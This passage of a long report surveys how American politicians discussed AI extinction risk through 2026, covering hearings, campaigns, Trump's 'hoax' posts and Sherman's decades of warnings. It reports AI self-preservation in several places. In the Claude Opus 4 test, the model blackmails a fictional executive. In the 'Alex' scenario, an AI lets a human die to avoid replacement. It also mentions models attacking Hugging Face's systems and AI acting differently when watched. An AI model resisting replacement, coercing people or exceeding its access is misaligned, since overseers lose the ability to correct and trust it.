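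The argument's weakness is that it concerns the companies' motives, which are poor evidence about the danger. Companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do. The argument also works better against some rules than others. A licence that every developer needs would probably protect the largest companies, but a rule that covers only the most powerful models would mainly burden them. Vance's position was milder than the metaphor. In the same remarks, he called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would deal with the risks and keep America ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

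### The hopefuls before September 2026

Until late in the summer of 2026, most potential 2028 presidential candidates treated AI as an economic or local matter. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a congresswoman from New York, warned at a hearing in late 2025 of "2008-style threats to economic stability" if an AI bubble burst, according to *AI becomes a political wedge issue, creating odd bedfellows across parties*. Around the same time, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said that AI could undercut white-collar jobs. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut went further, fearing that the "economic and the spiritual impacts" of advanced AI could bring down democracy in America and many other countries. Murphy did not say that the collapse would be permanent, though a permanent collapse of democracy everywhere might count as an existential catastrophe.

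Ocasio-Cortez later focused on data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) reported that in December 2025 her spokesperson would not say whether she supported a moratorium on building them, and pointed to her remarks about "real public health consequences". In 2026 she was "all in" on a moratorium, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, and at a hearing she held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data centre. A moratorium would slow AI down, so someone afraid of extinction might welcome her support. But the evidence she showed at the hearing was about water, and her support should not be read as a view about superintelligence.

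In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI development. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, Otterbein and Thompson (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates whether they supported his demand that AI companies "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None embraced it, and only one gave a direct answer. About half did not reply, among them Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California.

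Almost nobody criticised Sanders either. The exception was Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, who said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" The question is a good one, because a pause is only useful if somebody has a plan for the time. Researchers might use it to work on alignment, and governments to negotiate a treaty. Emanuel, however, wanted a plan for "America's energy needs", with faster permits and technology companies paying to upgrade the grid. Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker also focused on electricity, citing a bill to make data centres cover their own energy costs.

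Their caution is understandable. A candidate who backed a pause would face two years of accusations of handing the lead to China, while one who opposed it could look foolish after the next accident. Data centres were a safer subject, since 70% of voters in a Fox News poll opposed building one nearby. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought the party was being "overly cautious" and that Vance might back a data centre moratorium before it did.

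### What changed in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a post on X he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and added that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites a count of at least 22 politicians (two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives) who answered the post within a day with calls for legislation. All but three were Democrats. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

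The next table compares what some of the hopefuls told Otterbein and Thompson, or had done by August, with what they said after Coxon's post.

| Hopeful | By August 2026 | After 8 September 2026 | Source of the later statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Buttigieg | No reply | AI "of course" "poses a threat to humanity"; regulate it like nuclear energy or aviation | Beeton |
| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Had revoked tax breaks for data centres | Spoke of "the threat AI poses to humanity"; wanted immediate action from industry and Washington | Beeton |
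| Chris Murphy | Called talk of ethical AI "whitewash" | Companies are in a race "to build a death machine"; regulate them so that research can go on safely | Beeton |
| Ro Khanna, congressman for Silicon Valley | Supported some form of data centre pause | A federal agency for AI; criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | Beeton |
| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | No data centres where residents don't want them | A fund for affected workers, with money from AI companies | Colvin |
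| Josh Shapiro, governor of Pennsylvania | His administration criticised "irresponsible" data centres | Federal rules with independent oversight that "prioritize safety above all else" | Colvin |
| Gavin Newsom | No reply | "Washington, D.C. needs to do its job" | Colvin |

Buttigieg, Pritzker and Murphy were now themselves speaking of a danger to human survival. In 2019 Buttigieg had worried that America would have too little AI to defend its warships. But on 13 September 2026, in a television appearance that Beeton describes, he wanted federal control of the technology. In another clip from Rupar, he said he was "shocked" that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had just warned against moving too quickly, and that it was "deeply dangerous" for Congress "to sit on its hands".

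Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia offered the fullest programme. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) quotes him telling a campaign rally that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation and "lead the world toward an AI treaty". He also wanted to "fortify the nation against bioterrorism", so he had at least two dangers in mind. Defences against engineered viruses would help if a terrorist used AI to design one, but inspectors and a treaty make more sense for a system that its own makers could not control. Ossoff was running for re-election in a state that Trump had won, and he used the speech to mock an "ancient establishment, barely capable of email".

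In a speech on 17 September, Shapiro admitted that a state could do little about a global technology, and said it would take national "and, in fact, international, leadership and collaboration". He had already signed an order on how Pennsylvania's government uses generative AI. Newsom, who had also signed an order, made a similar concession on his podcast the next day.

None of the hopefuls went as far as Sanders, who wanted the companies to stop. They wanted the companies to continue under supervision, and Murphy said so outright. Still, some of their proposals were stronger than anything Yang had offered in 2019. Yang's Department of Technology would have monitored and advised, whereas under Khanna's plan an official could refuse to certify a model, and releasing it anyway would be a crime. Even certification might come too late in the worst case, because a dangerous system could do harm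 while still in the laboratory, before the company applied for a certificate.

The reason the hopefuls changed their language so quickly is less clear. The most alarming technical event had come in July, when OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, yet the candidates still avoided the question in the August survey. In September, insiders were newly speaking openly, and to a very large audience (Coxon's post had 176 million views). Politicians could reasonably take testimony from inside the laboratories as evidence, and they could also see that the subject had become popular. Colvin reports that Democrats sensed "a political opening", and Beeton says that several likely contenders had to catch up. Both explanations are probably true of most of the hopefuls, and their statements give no way to separate the two.

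### Trump's case against the warnings

Trump's first response, on 13 September, was fairly mild. During a visit to Ireland, he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation, without giving details, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). In another of his six posts that day, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would be "marching into our Cities, and getting rid of us all", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

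This was a denial of existential risk in the strict sense, and it was much clearer than most politicians' warnings. It was also a change from 2024, when Trump had called AI alarming. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump has been an "accelerationist", someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, "from the start". That description fits Trump's policies better than it fits his earlier remarks.

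He gave several reasons, the strongest of which was competition with China. "Whoever wins AI — wins!" he wrote in a post that Edelson (2026) reproduces in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*, and he said that the United States was leading by a lot. If AI is as powerful as both sides believe, a country that slows down alone takes a real risk, and those who want a slowdown need to address it. Ossoff proposed a treaty. Altman also wanted international coordination, and held that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". To support his view, Trump claimed that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Stan (2026) points out in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump did not say where Xi had announced it.

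Trump also doubted the executives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." His reason for suspicion is hard to reconcile with Vance's, which was that the companies wanted rules because they would profit from them. If the rules would ruin the companies, as Trump wrote, then greed cannot explain why the executives asked for them, and the simplest remaining explanation is that they are frightened. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, according to Basu. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated operation connected with the election and with competition from open-source AI. Both the groups that worry about AI and their opponents have wealthy donors.

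Trump also argued that the government needed no new powers. "We already have tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies!" he wrote. He said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and it had in fact temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, so the government did have some power to act. But criminal law mostly punishes people after the damage is done, which is little use against a disaster that kills everyone. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a safeguard that would depend on who succeeded him.

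He compared the warnings to earlier alarms he considered false, chiefly climate change and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that on 21 September he again attacked "the same people" for predicting that everyone would die. It is fair to judge forecasters by their record, but climate change is not a hoax, and the AI executives he was answering had built their reputations in computing. His economic argument was stronger. AI and data centres had brought enormous investment, and he told his readers not to "kill the Golden Goose". Nobody disputes that a slowdown would be expensive. The disagreement is about whether the danger justifies the expense, and his argument that it doesn't depends on dismissing the danger as a "hoax".

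Trump did not act entirely as if he believed it. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force", modelled on the Space Force from his first term, and said the government would help the industry grow but would also be "looking for BAD" (Earle, 2026, *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*). Ten days later, after technology executives signed an agreement with him, he praised their "tremendous self-policing" and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry. He was willing to draw its members from industry leaders (Leeman, 2026, *Trump Says Bill Gates Loves AI*).

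At the same meeting with reporters, Yamiche Alcindor of NBC News reminded Trump that Bill Gates had said unchecked AI could "cause a billion deaths". Trump replied that Gates was no longer saying that. Alcindor said Gates had said it on Sunday, two days before. "Well, I don't care what he said Sunday," Trump answered, saying that Gates had gone "the opposite" way on Monday. A billion deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but not strictly an existential one if the survivors recovered.

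### After the midterms

By December 2026 the next presidential race had informally begun. Stokel-Walker's guide covers eight possible candidates, the Republicans Vance, DeSantis and Marco Rubio and the Democrats Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez, Ossoff, Harris and Buttigieg. He concludes that the front-runners have already taken clearly different positions. He also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from election day in which 42% of registered voters said limiting data centres was very important or the most important issue to them.

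The Republicans are less free than the Democrats to choose their own position on AI risk. Vance is Trump's vice president and Rubio is his Secretary of State, so either would find it awkward to warn of a danger that the president calls a hoax. DeSantis, who holds his own office in Florida, can differ from Trump more easily, as he did when he warned about white-collar jobs. Among the Democrats, Buttigieg has taken the view that AI threatens humanity, while Ocasio-Cortez has based her case on water, health and the economy. If a moderator asked about the issue, a primary between those two would give voters a choice that the 2019 debates did not.

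## What members of Congress and candidates for Congress said: hearings, interviews and rallies

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, had been warning the House of Representatives about a threat to humanity from AI for 26 years by the time the 2028 presidential hopefuls began to speak of it. Other members raised the subject later, some as a joke, some as a problem with China, and many as someone else's opinion.

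### Brad Sherman and "engineered intelligence"

On 17 May 2000, near the end of a House speech that was mostly about trade, Sherman turned to a topic that he said had him "stumped". According to the Congressional Record (2000), he told the House that his staff had advised him to leave it alone because he would be the only one talking about it and would "look weird". He called the topic "engineered intelligence" and ranked it with nuclear proliferation and environmental catastrophe. He said biologists might create an animal cleverer than any human who had ever lived, or computer engineers might build machines that "may or may not regard us as their appropriate peers or masters". He wanted a national commission to study the question. He raised it again three weeks later, explaining that Washington traditionally creates a commission when it does not know what to do (Congressional Record, 6 June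 2000). Neither speech uses the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence", though both describe much the same thing.

Sherman has given versions of this speech ever since. A talk to a health care conference, posted as *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (2007), has the same title and opening as the statement he gave the House Science Committee in May 2019, while Yang was preparing for his first debate. In 2008 he chaired a hearing on genetic engineering, published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008). In his written statement he called engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons", because clever computers would help people build cleverer ones. He also complained that mockery was the easiest response, and admitted that no voter at a town hall had ever asked a member whether Congress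 was spending enough time on the subject. He probably believes the warning, since he has repeated it for decades even though it is unpopular and slightly embarrassing.

His argument depends on distinguishing intelligence from ambition, by which he means a survival instinct and a desire to change the world to survive. In *Engineered Intelligence* (2019), Sherman observed that his washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. Living things are ambitious because the ones that did not try to survive died out. Computers have no such ancestry, so even a highly intelligent one might not be ambitious. He had therefore urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to design computers to be as useful as possible without becoming self-aware, or at least without becoming ambitious.

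The aim is sensible, but Sherman may have underrated the difficulty, since almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to resist shutdown, with or without a survival instinct. In a House speech in April 2023, printed as *Issues of the Day* (2023), Sherman said that if you told the largest computer you planned to unplug it and sell it for parts, it would help you work out the price. Two years later, a witness told another House committee about a test in which an AI model tried blackmail to avoid being replaced. In June 2026, Sherman still said that the most powerful computers "don't seem to care if you unplug them".

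His forecasts have also changed. According to his 2019 statement, experts told the Science Committee in 2003 that computers would surpass human intelligence in roughly 25 years, or about 2028. In 2005 he told UCLA graduates that a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people was about three decades away. But in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he told the House that the issue would not affect anyone until the second half of the century, and compared current AI to a parrot. His estimate had moved back by at least 15 years as the technology sped up. When he returned to UCLA in 2026, he quoted his 2005 forecast but not the one from 2023, and joked about "the prophet that I obviously am", according to the Office of Congressman Brad Sherman's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026).

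He has been more consistent about the remedy. In 2023 he proposed spending a tenth of all AI research money on preventing machines from developing self-awareness, will and ambition, and on monitoring them for these traits. He said researchers should perhaps also check whether an AI knew they were watching. This check would be useful because a system that knows when people are observing it could behave well until they stop. By June 2026 he had put the idea into a bill.

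### Ted Cruz asks about Skynet

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired what his office called Congress's first hearing focused solely on AI, on 30 November 2016. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, includes his opening remarks, which covered medicine, self-driving cars, economic growth, privacy and the danger of "ceding leadership" to China and Russia. He mentioned "potential threats" near the end but said nothing about extinction or a loss of control.

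Cruz later brought that up as a joke, asking, "In a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" (Route Fifty, 2016). Skynet is the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Cruz also asked whether Elon Musk was right to worry that AI researchers were "summoning the demon", according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

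The witnesses answered him seriously. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that nothing like Skynet was possible with current technology, and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University called existing systems "idiot savants", good only at narrow tasks. But the whole panel thought it was time to start thinking about the dangers, and Horvitz said one of the hard problems was how to stop a system from changing its own program. The senators gave this little attention. Moore said the shortage of trained people was what kept him awake at night, and the panel mainly asked for more money for basic research.

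A senator who doesn't want to look weird can use a joke like this to ask about the end of the world. If people laugh, he can say he was only talking about a film. But the joke also makes it easy for everyone to move on quickly.

Cruz returned to the subject on his podcast in March 2025, when he asked Musk how likely it was that "killer robots" would annihilate humanity. Musk said "20% likely. Maybe 10%", according to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*. Creepy Catalog is a horror website, but GovTech's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* also mentions that Cruz asked Musk such a question. GovTech describes Cruz as a leader of the effort to let American AI companies grow "unfettered". In May 2025 he said it would be "catastrophic" if China won the AI race (Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

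After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Cruz went on the talk show *The View* and recalled Musk's estimate of a one-in-ten chance of extinction. He said his reaction had been "Holy crap". In the ten years since he asked about Skynet, Cruz has mostly repeated other people's fears. Most people would accept a good deal of regulation to avoid a risk that large. Cruz may not believe the figure, or he may think that regulation would only ensure that China built killer robots first.

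### How a warning about extinction became a question about jobs

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, brought up a sentence Altman had once written, and the U.S. Senate transcript records how it was discussed.

Blumenthal accurately quoted Altman's written statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and called that effect his own "biggest nightmare". He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was, and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

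Although the sentence was about human extinction, Blumenthal took it to be about jobs, and Altman did not correct him. Altman said that the effect on employment was hard to predict but that he expected "far greater jobs" in the future, and he described GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Blumenthal put the same questions to Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also talked about jobs, and about her company's training programmes.

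The next witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, gave his own view of jobs and then added, "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment." He pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, and said the committee ought to find out. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman began by saying that OpenAI had tried to be clear about the magnitude of the risks, and that jobs really mattered. He also told the senators, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," as quoted in CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023). This warning was much vaguer than the sentence Blumenthal had read to him.

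NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the media, changed the exchange again in its retelling. *OpenAI CEO* (2023) traced the quotation to a 2015 blog post and accused Altman of trying to "spin the focus" onto employment, but Blumenthal was the one who brought up jobs. Altman's fault was accepting a misreading that suited him, since the head of an AI company would rather discuss better jobs than the end of humanity in front of the Senate. He had not given up the fear, and two weeks later he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

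Blumenthal's motives are harder to judge. He had already mentioned employment in his opening remarks and may have wanted a striking quotation to return to the subject. Or he may have assumed that a sensible businessman could not have meant the sentence literally. Either way, a count of congressional references to human extinction would include this exchange, even though the senator was asking about jobs.

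Other senators at the hearing also kept to more familiar harms. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began his list with jobs, privacy and the manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. At a later hearing, Blumenthal came closer to discussing existential risk, citing experts who warned that AI could create biological threats or interfere with nuclear weapons, before returning to jobs (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

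Senators heard the warning more directly in September 2023, when Musk told them that AI could do great good but could also destroy civilisation, as Edgerton (2023) reports in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, had invited technology executives to the forum where Musk spoke, the first of a series on AI. Schumer held the forums behind closed doors, so the public depends on what the participants chose to tell reporters afterwards. By contrast, anyone can check who said what at Blumenthal's hearing, and in which order, and see that NewsBusters had it wrong.

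### Two races with China

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired a House hearing on 25 June 2025 titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* and opened it by declaring a new Cold War. Members of both parties went on to discuss AGI and the danger of machines escaping human control.

The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, showed a clip from *The Matrix*. According to the transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he said it showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", and he called this army a form of AGI. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to "surveil and suppress us at every turn". This second danger differs from the one in the film because it assumes that the Chinese Communist Party can control its AI.

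Krishnamoorthi seemed to see this himself. A moment later he said that no AGI should be released until people knew it was safe, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI". Few members of Congress had said so plainly that American AI should meet this condition too, and he said it at a hearing whose premise was that America had to win. He was working on a bill to require that AGI share human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

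One of the witnesses, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had become an AI policy lobbyist, said that America was in two races: one with China for commercial and military advantage, and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. He recommended "deregulation and acceleration" for the race with China. For the race towards superintelligence, he wanted a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control, and a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

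The same companies are running in both races, with the same chips, so if America speeds up to beat China, humanity has less time. Beall partly answered this by saying that the size of the lead matters more than the speed. If export controls on chips slow China down, America can be careful and still stay ahead. That depends on the controls working, and Beall himself cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year. Arms control talks also usually take a long time, so it seems late to start a dialogue when uncontrollable systems are already close.

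Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited a test in which his company had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional firm. Emails available to the model implied that the firm would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude tried to blackmail the executive by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark added that this was an extreme experimental situation and that nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. "We can manage this at home," he concluded, "but we can't manage this in China." However, the model in the test was American, and Clark had just said that models from every major laboratory did similar things.

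Krishnamoorthi asked Clark whether, in a related test, an AI called Alex had chosen to save itself from replacement and "essentially, kill the human", a man called Kyle, by letting him die. Clark started to explain that Anthropic put its models in extreme scenarios and that they sometimes did things it then had to study. "So the answer is yes," said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark agreed. Krishnamoorthi's summary made the warning starker, whereas Blumenthal had softened one by repeating it. The summary was true of the test, but someone who watched only that exchange would have heard that an AI chose to kill someone, and might not have realised that Kyle was fictional.

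The third witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, thought the greater danger was that America would "take counsel of our fears" and slow down enough for China to overtake it. Several Republicans in Congress were then trying to stop states from regulating AI, and Darin LaHood of Illinois asked whether state rules would hold the country back.

Ten months later, another group of House members met to discuss AI, and the conversation "took a turn toward the existential", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Min. Most of the worries it describes were smaller. One Democrat was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots, and a Republican asked about fake pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI might prevent American forces from killing an enemy because it judged the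 act immoral. This is a fear of losing control of AI, though an unusual one, because the AI would be disobeying on moral grounds.

### Sanders changes his mind, or at least his grammar

In the 2019 debates, Bernie Sanders used the word "existential" only for climate change. In a July 2025 interview with the technology site Gizmodo, mostly about unemployment and inequality, he said he tended to agree with those who expected massive job losses. On the larger danger, he cited the worries of "very, very knowledgeable people", one of whom he had spoken to that day, that humans would not be able to control AI and that it might control them. He called this "kind of the doomsday scenario".

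Sanders did not give this warning as his own, but he was fairly committed to it, since he introduced it by saying that it was not science fiction. By the spring of 2026 he was giving the warning himself. At the end of April he held a public discussion at the Capitol with four researchers, two of them in Beijing. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has a transcript. He began with jobs, mental health, privacy and elections, then said that another development could be even more frightening. If AI became smarter than people, he said, humanity "could lose control over this technology with catastrophic consequences". He said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes".

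He still quoted experts at length, but now to support a claim he had made himself. One was Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. A more surprising choice was David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Sacks had once used Sherman's phrase, "a potential successor species", to describe AGI in a since-deleted tweet, though he now dismisses such talk.

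Sanders told the audience that in the Senate "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat". This was a little unfair, since he had just quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who had testified there a few days earlier that the companies did not know whether they could control their machines. Cruz and Blumenthal had also raised the subject, though neither stayed on it for long. If "serious" means that senators argued about how likely the danger was and what to do about it, Sanders was probably right.

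Sanders's own event was also a weak argument, because he asked the panel whether people like Hinton were exaggerating after inviting people who were very unlikely to say yes. David Krueger of the University of Montreal had initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and the other three had backed a call to stop the development of superintelligence. Krueger put the risk above 50% if nobody acted. "That is very comforting," Sanders said. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, retold the blackmail story, and Sanders concluded that people who work on AI should not have affairs. Tegmark left out that the model had resorted to blackmail only in some versions of the test.

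Sanders often restated what his guests had told him as a "bottom line", and each time he left something out. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. But he also said that AI could do catastrophic harm without superintelligence, because people misunderstood current systems and credited them with real understanding or emotions. Sanders summed this up as a concern that the technology "could escape us with calamitous impacts", and Zeng agreed when asked if that was correct. Zeng later disagreed with Krueger, saying that a superintelligence might be extremely altruistic if people first learned to treat other species better.

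The other Chinese guest, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, said international efforts to control AI were "fragmented". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, governments moving more slowly than the technology, and bad relations between the main AI powers. He also denied that America and China were really in a race. He thought they could work together on safety standards, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe".

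Critics objected to the guest list. Fox News reported that Sanders was "drawing scrutiny for cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the US set the global standard. The critics had some reason to be wary. Xue chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, and Zeng sits on it, so neither was likely to criticise Beijing strongly. But if Sanders wanted to know whether China might accept limits on AI, he had to talk to people with some influence there. Bessent also assumed that the danger depends on who writes the rules, while Sanders was worried about AI that would not follow any rules, whoever wrote them.

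By August, Sanders wanted the companies to stop altogether, a demand that he also put into a bill.

### The 2026 campaigns

After Coxon's post in September 2026, members who had said little about the subject began to make statements like Sherman's. In a television interview that Colvin quotes, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said he worried about AI "as a true existential threat". He said it was the first technology able to destroy humanity "that could be controlled by not humans". He wanted the Senate's Republican leaders to set up a select committee on AI as soon as possible, which is close to what Sherman had asked for in 2000.

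In Michigan, both nominees for an open Senate seat called for AI development to slow down. The Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, told a town hall on 11 September that AI was keeping him up at night and described it as an existential risk. "We need to all hit pause," he said. He wanted to halt research on the most advanced systems, create a new regulator and turn AI companies into public benefit corporations, which must consider the public good as well as profit. He also wanted to ban the use of AI to deny medical care, hire or sack people, or fire a weapon. The bans would do little about a system that escaped its makers' control, but the halt might help if other countries joined it.

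Three days later the Republican, Mike Rogers, responded to Dario Amodei's essay by writing on X that "we must slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up and put stricter safeguards in place. Rogers did not mention extinction, and a slowdown is much less than a halt. It was still a bold statement for a Republican on 14 September, the day Trump called the danger a hoax. Both Michigan candidates were now urging caution, though to different degrees, so neither could easily accuse the other of handing the future to China.

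Most candidates further down the ballot did not follow them. Colvin describes a rally that week for Cait Conley, a Democrat running for a closely fought House seat in New York. The crowd cheered when she promised to ban data centres, but nobody there directly mentioned AI itself or its wider risks. One reason for this silence was fear of the industry's money. AI companies had spent millions that summer to defeat Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill, in his primary for Congress. A House candidate with a small budget could reasonably decide that mentioning superintelligence was not worth the risk of becoming the next target. The threat is weaker in a race like Michigan's, because an industry group gains little by attacking one candidate if the other wants to slow AI too.

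Bores had another explanation for the popularity of data centres as an issue, calling them "the first time that AI is meeting democracy". A town can refuse planning permission for a building, but it has no vote on what a laboratory in San Francisco trains next, so people put all their worries about AI into the fight over the building. If he is right, some of those who cheered Conley were also afraid of the technology, but it's impossible to tell from the cheering how many, since others presumably just didn't want a noisy warehouse next door that would push up their electricity bills.

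## Where the ideas came from: politicians' own accounts of books, films, advisers and executives

Most politicians who have said that AI could destroy humanity got the idea from someone else, and several have named their sources, including physicists, technology executives and a forecast about the year 2027. In President Biden's case, an aide named a Tom Cruise film. Such an account shows that the politician, or whoever drafted the text, knew of the source. It is weaker evidence that the source changed the politician's mind, because people often misjudge what persuaded them and politicians have to consider how their audience will react.

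### Clinton and "the rise of the robots"

Hillary Clinton gave the fullest account in *What Happened* (2017), her memoir of the 2016 campaign. She wrote that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned that AI "could one day pose an existential security threat". She quoted Musk calling AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked readers whether they had ever seen a film about machines thinking for themselves "that ends well".

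After relaying this warning, she described her own reaction. After each visit to Silicon Valley during the campaign, "I came home more alarmed about this", she wrote. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall meeting in Iowa, which traditionally votes first in the primaries. "Maybe I should have," she added. She didn't say whom she had met in California or what they had told her. Candidates go there largely to raise money, so it is reasonable to guess that she met donors.

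Clinton published this after she had lost, and it is hard to know how much the subject worried her during the campaign. A commenter who looked quickly through her 2016 campaign website found no mention of it, which fits her story about nervous staff but would also fit a candidate who hardly thought about the subject until later. Musk appears to have made the remark she quotes in July 2017, eight months after the election, so at least part of the passage reflects what she was reading while she finished the book. The story also flatters her, because in it she saw a danger early and cautious advisers kept her quiet. Still, she admits that she kept quiet, and nothing in the record contradicts her account of the visits.

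She returned to the subject on 22 November 2017, when the radio host Hugh Hewitt asked her about big technology companies. "A lot of really smart people are sounding an alarm that we're not hearing," she said, naming Gates, Musk and Hawking, according to Becker's Hospital Review. "And their alarm is artificial intelligence is not our friend." She then turned to driverless cars, which could put millions of drivers out of work, and said the country was "totally unprepared". She also worried that companies recorded everything people said and wrote online, and that somebody could use it against them. Tracy, in *Hillary Clinton says the U.S. isn't ready for the impact of AI*, identifies jobs and surveillance as the two areas where she expected devastating harm. Musk and Hawking had warned about human survival, but she used their names to introduce two other problems, much as Senator Richard Blumenthal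 used Altman's sentence six years later.

Some headlines and articles made Clinton sound more alarmed than she was. Business Insider's *Artificial intelligence is not our friend* printed those words as her own opinion, omitting the phrase "their alarm is", which Becker's Hospital Review and Inverse both kept. Tracy wrote that "super-intelligent robots" kept both Clinton and Musk up at night, but neither of the harms he then described requires such a robot.

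She also told Hewitt that if she had won, she would have appointed a blue-ribbon commission of people with different kinds of expertise to work out a national policy on AI. Brad Sherman had asked the House for much the same thing in 2000. Eldred objected in *Hillary Clinton's Narrow AI Take* that she was treating AI as one threat with one solution, a habit he blamed partly on Hollywood. In his view, no single commission could write a policy for everything AI affects, which includes policing, employment, warfare, privacy and eventually perhaps human survival. He wanted the people who write laws in every area to learn about AI instead. This is a good objection to a commission that covers both jobs and surveillance, but it is less persuasive about existential risk, which is a fairly specific problem that a small expert body could study.

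### The book behind the famous names

Three of the four people Clinton named had publicly praised the same book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Musk and Gates recommended it, and Altman called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject in a 2015 blog post, which also contains the sentence Blumenthal read out in the Senate. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) recounts that *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book about catastrophes in general, which Bostrom was writing at the Future of Humanity Institute, his research group at Oxford, and that the chapter outgrew the rest.

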